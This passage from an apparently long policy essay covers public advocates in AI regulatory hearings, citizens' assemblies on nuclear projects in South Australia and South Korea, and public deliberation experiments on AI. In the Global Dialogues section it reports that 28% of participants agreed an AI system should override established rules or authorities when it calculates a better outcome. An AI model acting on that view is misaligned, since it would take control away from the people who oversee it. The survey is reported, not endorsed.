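The engineer knows more than the advocate about how criminals attack hospitals, so the two would need to keep talking. British courts use security-cleared special advocates in some national security cases, and these lawyers generally cannot discuss a case with the person they represent after seeing the secret evidence. An advocate in an AI hearing should be able to ask outside experts questions once the regulator has checked that the questions reveal nothing dangerous. For example, asking whether 20 accounts would be enough reveals very little.

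### Objections

The office might come to sympathise with the companies it is supposed to challenge. Few people understand frontier models well enough to do the work, and most of them have worked for a developer or may want to. Patel and Koreh found a similar weakness in the surveillance court's pool, which was weighted towards former senior national security officials and prosecutors. They did not doubt these lawyers' ability, but thought that choosing them added to a perception that the court resists civil liberties arguments. A legislature could ban staff from joining a developer for two years after they leave, though this would make recruitment harder. It could also set the levy by law so that a company could not threaten the office's budget. Neither measure would help if a governor who wanted the industry's support appointed a passive director.

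Funding outside groups is a useful safeguard against a weak public advocate. But without a public advocate's office, the best-organised groups tend to dominate. Ontario relied on private representatives in its energy cases, and Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario’s Energy Sector* (2016) reported that large industrial and commercial customers dominated.

In 1976 the NRC raised a second objection, that an advocate would repeat work the regulator's staff already do. The California Legislature's *Cal. Pub. Util. Code § 1802.5* (1992) addresses this by allowing payment for work that adds to the staff's case, as long as that work makes a substantial contribution. The objection will be weaker for frontier AI until a state creates an expert regulator to judge the plans. After that, the advocate could concentrate on the points where it disagrees with the staff.

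The hardest objection is that nobody can say what the public wants from AI. Nearly all utility customers want lower bills, although households and factories disagree about who should pay. People disagree much more about whether a developer should release a useful but risky model now or in six months. An advocate who always argued for delay would not represent patients waiting for a drug that the model might help discover.

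A narrow mandate would avoid part of this problem. The advocate could argue only that a plan fails to meet the legal standard or that the evidence does not support it, leaving the developer to make the case for the model's benefits. Whether 20 accounts are enough to test a safeguard is mostly a technical question, and people who disagree about AI in general could accept the same answer. But the advocate cannot say that a plan falls short until someone has decided how much risk to tolerate. That question is less technical, and an unelected director has no special claim to answer it.

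## Citizens' assemblies on nuclear power and AI

A citizens' assembly can help decide how much risk a safety plan may leave. Its members are residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. They do not need legal standing, a lawyer or knowledge of the subject. Governments have asked assemblies to consider major nuclear decisions, and since 2023 companies, universities and governments have used similar methods for AI.

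### How an assembly works

Organisers start by inviting a large random sample of the population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on consent to the use of data, explains that a second lottery then picks the members from those who accept. Organisers usually adjust this lottery so that the members resemble the population in age, sex, education and region. Otherwise the assembly would have too many people who already follow politics or have free weekends.

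The members read briefing material and hear from experts and campaigners on different sides. They then talk in small groups, usually with a facilitator who stops a few people from dominating. In one design, the deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey the sample before and after the discussions to measure how opinions changed. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* presents this as a remedy for ordinary polls, which record first impressions of subjects people have had little reason to study.

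Some assemblies write their own proposals. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, considers this much harder than taking part in a deliberative poll, which Reber regards as little more than an interactive survey. The difference could be important for a safety plan, because members who write proposals can suggest a safeguard that the organisers never considered, while those who answer a survey can only choose from its options.

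The sponsor of a citizens' assembly, usually a government, chooses the question and decides what to do with the recommendations. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made assemblies a permanent part of city government, but most sponsors have no legal duty to follow what an assembly recommends. Some sponsors promise a written reply or a vote in parliament, but assembly members, unlike NRC intervenors, have no right to a ruling.

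### South Australia's jury on nuclear waste

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia pursue storing other countries' nuclear waste, which it expected to earn the state billions of dollars. The premier, Jay Weatherill, asked a "citizens' jury" of more than 300 residents under what circumstances, if any, the state could go ahead. The jury met for six days in October and November.

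Two-thirds of the jurors did not want the nuclear waste "under any circumstances", according to The New Daily's *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all* (2017). The jury's report questioned the economic forecasts and the government's ability to manage the project, and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. The two-thirds figure reflects the jurors' final position, so it cannot show how many changed their minds.

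Days later the opposition leader, Steven Marshall, withdrew his party's support. Nigel McBride, who ran the state's main business association, told the local news site InDaily that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead" (*DUMPED*, 2016). Weatherill disagreed, and World Nuclear News' *Discussions to continue on South Australian waste disposal* reported that he would keep discussing the plan and hold a referendum to restore "bipartisanship and broad social consent". Mark Parnell, a Greens member of the state parliament, pointed out that Weatherill had previously opposed a referendum, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Procedure* (2017). In June 2017 Weatherill gave up both the plan and the referendum.

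The jury helped to stop the project, and so did the other main party's promise to oppose it. A waste store has to operate for many decades, so no government could easily start one over that party's opposition. Weatherill's first response shows a weakness of advisory assemblies, since a sponsor who dislikes the answer can look for another way to ask the question.

### South Korea's panel on Shin-Kori 5 and 6

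Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in May 2017 after promising to scrap two half-built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near the city of Ulsan. They were almost 30% complete, and the companies building them had already spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Moon's government paused the work and appointed a nine-member committee to run a deliberative poll. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reports that he promised to follow the poll's result "no matter what".

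The national nuclear regulator had approved construction in 2016, so the panel had to decide only whether the country should finish the reactors, not whether they met the safety rules. Members still rated safety the most important consideration, at 6.7 on a seven-point scale.

#### Choosing and informing the members

The committee surveyed 20,000 people, balanced by region, sex and age, and 5,981 of them were interested in taking part. It drew 500 at random, matching the wider sample's age, sex and views on the reactors. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, 478 came to the orientation in September and 471 stayed to vote in October.

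Each member received a 70-page book. The committee wrote the chapters on the process and on nuclear power, and supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter making their case. The supporters' chapter came first in half the copies, and the opponents' chapter came first in the other half. Nuclear experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. Members could also watch 11 online lectures and send questions to experts from both sides.

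They then spent three days together in the city of Cheonan. In each of four sessions, the two sides gave presentations and groups of nine or ten members talked for an hour. In a very short version of cross-examination, each group could ask each side one question. That side had two minutes to answer, the other side had two minutes to rebut, and the first side had one more minute to reply. Members complained that an hour was not enough for ten people, especially as they spent much of it agreeing on their question.

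#### The result and the government's response

The panel voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the reactors. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that about 130 members were undecided before the three days in Cheonan and about 13 afterwards. *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018) reports that most of the undecided chose to finish the reactors. The committee's head said that support grew in every age group, most sharply among people in their twenties and thirties (World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

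In a separate question, 53.2% of the same people favoured reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power in the long run, 35.5% favoured the current level and 9.7% wanted more. A yes-or-no referendum on nuclear power would not have separated support for finishing the reactors from support for nuclear power in the long run. Isozaki infers that many members saw finishing the reactors as the practical choice until renewable energy could replace them.

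Moon kept his promise by ordering work to resume, and he asked the people who had voted for him to accept the result, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The pause had cost about 100 billion won ($88 million). He also said the government would not allow any new reactors, in line with the panel's other recommendation. The next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, was not bound by Moon's promise and reversed that policy in 2022.

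#### Who set the question

In *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, Huang, Chen and Park (2021) criticised the government's control of the process, after interviewing people on both sides of the nuclear debates in South Korea and Taiwan. The government restricted the decision to two reactors instead of asking whether South Korea should use nuclear power at all. It allowed three months, which fitted the energy ministry's deadline for a new electricity plan. Some interviewees suspected that Moon wanted the panel to take the blame for a broken election promise.

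Anti-nuclear groups asked for extra places for young people and residents near nuclear plants, but the government refused. Its refusal was nearly the reverse of the NRC's proximity presumption. If 2% of Koreans lived near a plant, a proportional panel of 471 would include about nine of them. Nine votes would rarely change the result, although their accounts of living near a plant might persuade other panelists.

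Commentators on the other side complained that Moon had pressured the panel to reject the reactors by stopping work first. The panel voted in favour of the reactors, so the pressure cannot have been decisive, and the government had less control over the outcome than over the question. The committee had also let both camps strike out candidates they considered biased for its nine seats.

Deliberation does not seem to favour one side of the nuclear debate. Matsui (2020) compared two countries and found that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in Japan's 2012 deliberative poll, held the year after the Fukushima accident.

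### Public deliberation on AI

#### The company experiments of 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decisions about AI. It suggested questions about chatbot behaviour, such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures. The ten teams recruited different people and used different methods, so they did not produce a single result. One team included vTaiwan, a civic technology community. The team's project, described in vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, dealt with who should make decisions about AI and under what oversight.

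OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind it. It later formed a team to continue the work, and in 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries about its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. It then changed parts of the document that respondents disagreed with. The public therefore influenced the company's rules, but through a survey, and the Model Spec is separate from OpenAI's frontier AI safety plan.

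Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions online. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles, and used it to train a small experimental model. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written itself. The public's version emphasised impartiality and accessibility more, and the resulting model showed less social bias in tests while performing about as well at language and mathematics.

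In 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude, though the experiment did not replace the constitution of its commercial models. Few other public exercises have demonstrably changed the rules for a released model. But the participants never met or heard expert evidence, so the method was closer to a structured survey than an assembly.

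Meta ran community forums with Stanford in which people discussed harassment in virtual reality (2022) and how AI chatbots should behave (2023). *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed data on 6,342 people from the first forum and 1,529 from the second, across 32 countries in all. It compared people who joined the discussions with people who only answered the surveys. When people were ranked by their opinions on each question, those who joined the discussions changed places more on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Someone on one side of the group might end up near the middle or on the other side.

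The discussions evidently made people reconsider, though this does not show that their new opinions were better. The discussions also did not reliably produce agreement. Opinions in the discussion groups sometimes converged and sometimes spread out, while opinions among people who only answered surveys moved closer together. In a third event, with 617 people, groups tended to move towards positions that members had supported aloud, particularly when those members gave good reasons. Whether an argument was new made no such difference. Meta is not known to have changed a particular model because of the forums.

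#### Belgium in 2024 and Switzerland in 2025

During its presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024, Belgium convened a panel of 60 residents chosen by lot. They met over three weekends to discuss what the EU should do about AI. Members saw benefits in the technology but wanted public oversight and better education about it. The panel came too late to shape the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, because negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, two months before the first session.

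A Swiss assembly in November 2025 is better documented, and its organisers' records show who dropped out at each stage of recruitment. The EPFL AI Center, a university research centre, and the University of Geneva wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, according to the Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them.

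| Group | People | University education | On the political right (8 to 10 on a 10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing and available | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the questionnaire respondents as a whole. The people chosen by the adjusted lottery were less well educated than the respondents, and the political gap was smaller. The lottery could not correct for the roughly 90% of households that never replied, and the organisers suspected that the technical subject had put some people off.

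Before the assembly met, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Only 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities. The 40 members wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, measures against cybercrime and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

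One proposal was long-term research funding, which could benefit an organiser like the EPFL AI Center. There is no evidence that the organisers steered members towards it, but a developer that hosted an assembly on its own safety plan would also be suspected of steering its members, and would start with far less public trust. Nobody had promised to act on the proposals, so the members could only present them "in the hope that they will be well received".

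#### Global dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since tried to consult a worldwide public. In 2025 it ran six "Global Dialogues" with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, its review of the year. It balanced the sample across groups and used AI to translate and help run the discussions. Participants often supported transparency and a way to challenge automated decisions. Some of their other answers might surprise a regulator:

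- 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives
- 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome

The project turns such views into tests that developers can run on their models. In a separate exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias. The project's research director, Agnew, has also described work to check whether AI "digital twins" accurately predict how groups of people would answer. Companies that came to trust the twins might stop consulting people directly.

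The review says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the dialogues, and that the project's tests influenced decisions about training and releasing models. It does not identify a model whose release changed or a safety plan that a company rewrote. OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in the project and Google's charity helps fund it, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. The project aims to make public input part of release decisions by 2027.

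In June 2026 a group of invited organisations and experts recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI in Britain, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The government would have to decide whether to create one.

### Asking the public how much risk is acceptable

No citizens' assembly is known to have judged a frontier AI safety plan, or to have said what chance of a catastrophe would be acceptable. Experts have done most of this work. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of more than 200 experts estimated that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two meetings of people from universities,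 industry, campaign groups and government.

Estimating a risk does not settle whether to accept it. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) asks what level of existential risk, if any, society should accept in order to develop advanced AI, and proposes deliberative polls as a way to answer. *Why deliberative polling?*, an opinion article published in the Korea JoongAng Daily before the Korean poll, made a similar argument about reactors, asking whose values technocrats would use if they decided alone.

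An assembly could usefully decide how much the public should have to gain before a developer may take a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster. Regulators already use numbers like this, such as the NRC's limit on the yearly chance of an aircraft crash at Skull Valley. An assembly could recommend the limit, and engineers and judges could then argue about whether a plan meets it. The assembly would be a poor judge of whether 20 accounts are enough to test the safeguard that worried the Fresno engineer.

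Setting a limit on risk would work less well for AI than for aircraft, because experts have no agreed way to calculate the risk. If nobody can measure whether a plan meets the limit, the limit might make the plan look publicly approved without constraining it. The assembly could avoid this problem by recommending rules that an inspector can check, such as a ban on releasing a model until an outside group has tried and failed to break its safeguards. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that supporting deliberative democracy in general does not settle which questions about AI an assembly should handle.

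Assembly members would need evidence, and some of the best evidence is secret. A government cannot easily give security clearance to 40 people picked by lot, and excluding those who fail a background check would make the selection less random. A public advocate with clearance could examine the developer's test results and tell the assembly in general terms how reliable they are, but the members would have to trust the advocate's account.

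### Do sponsors follow the recommendations?

The OECD collected evidence on assemblies for its 2020 report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. Where it could find out what had happened, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of cases and none in about one in ten. These figures probably overstate assemblies' influence, because authorities are more likely to publish a success and may have planned to do some of what the members recommended anyway.

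Larger and more disruptive recommendations seem to fare worse. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. After its deliberative poll, Japan's government adopted a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost an election three months later and its successor dropped the goal. In the United States, Reber observes, senior officials in both the Trump and Biden administrations showed little interest in proposals from citizens' assemblies.

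A credible promise may also improve the deliberation. *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compared two Korean nuclear cases and concluded that deliberation is more effective when participants think the outcome might be accepted. Two cases are too few to prove this, but the attendance at Shin-Kori is consistent with it, since 471 of the 478 people who came to the orientation stayed for a month. Another Korean exercise, on used nuclear fuel, went badly. Its chairman resigned in 2020 and called it a "half-hearted" public debate, a description the industry ministry disputed, according to Kim, in *Ministry of Industry*.

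### Do other people trust the result?

An assembly of 40 or even 500 people leaves almost everyone out, so its influence depends partly on whether the rest of the public accepts it. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested this in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), an experiment in which 3,102 people in Belgium read about a political decision made with or without an assembly. Support for the political system was higher when the government had consulted an assembly and adopted all its recommendations than when elected politicians had decided alone, and lower when the government had consulted an assembly and ignored it.

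The experiment used an invented case, and people might care more about a real one. Still, it suggests that a developer or government could lose trust by holding an assembly on AI risk without intending to use its answer. People can also accept a result without agreeing with it. After the Shin-Kori decision, Korean environmental groups said they respected it, while opposition parties demanded that Moon apologise for the cost of the pause. Participedia cites a 2018 study that found a rise in anti-nuclear feeling after the decision, so the panel's conclusion did not settle the argument for people who had not spent a month studying the issue.

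### Sampling the world

The strongest argument for using assemblies on AI is that they do not have to decide who is affected. A court has to ask whether a hospital in Lyon faces a more direct danger than anyone else, while an assembly can include people from France in proportion to their numbers. In a worldwide assembly of 1,000 people, about 40 would be American, although many of the leading developers are based in the United States and governed by its laws. Meta's forums and the Global Dialogues suggest that recruiting across dozens of countries is practical, at least among people with internet access.

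Representing the whole world would also leave an assembly with little power. California's legislature answers to Californians, and a developer answers to its shareholders and regulators, so neither has an obvious reason to follow the decisions of 960 people from other countries. A 40-person assembly chosen by simple random sampling would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a vote of 24 to 16 would be weak evidence of what the whole public would think after the same discussions. Small assemblies are better suited to writing proposals, which a larger sample could then vote on.

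The sponsor would still choose the question. A developer could ask members which safeguards it should add to a model instead of whether it should release the model, much as Moon's government asked about two reactors instead of nuclear power as a whole. It would help to let both sides remove organisers they distrust, as Korea did, and to let members change the question. A law could also require the developer to publish a reasoned reply to each recommendation by a fixed date. No current AI law requires this, so members would have to rely on the sponsor's word, as the Korean panel relied on Moon's.
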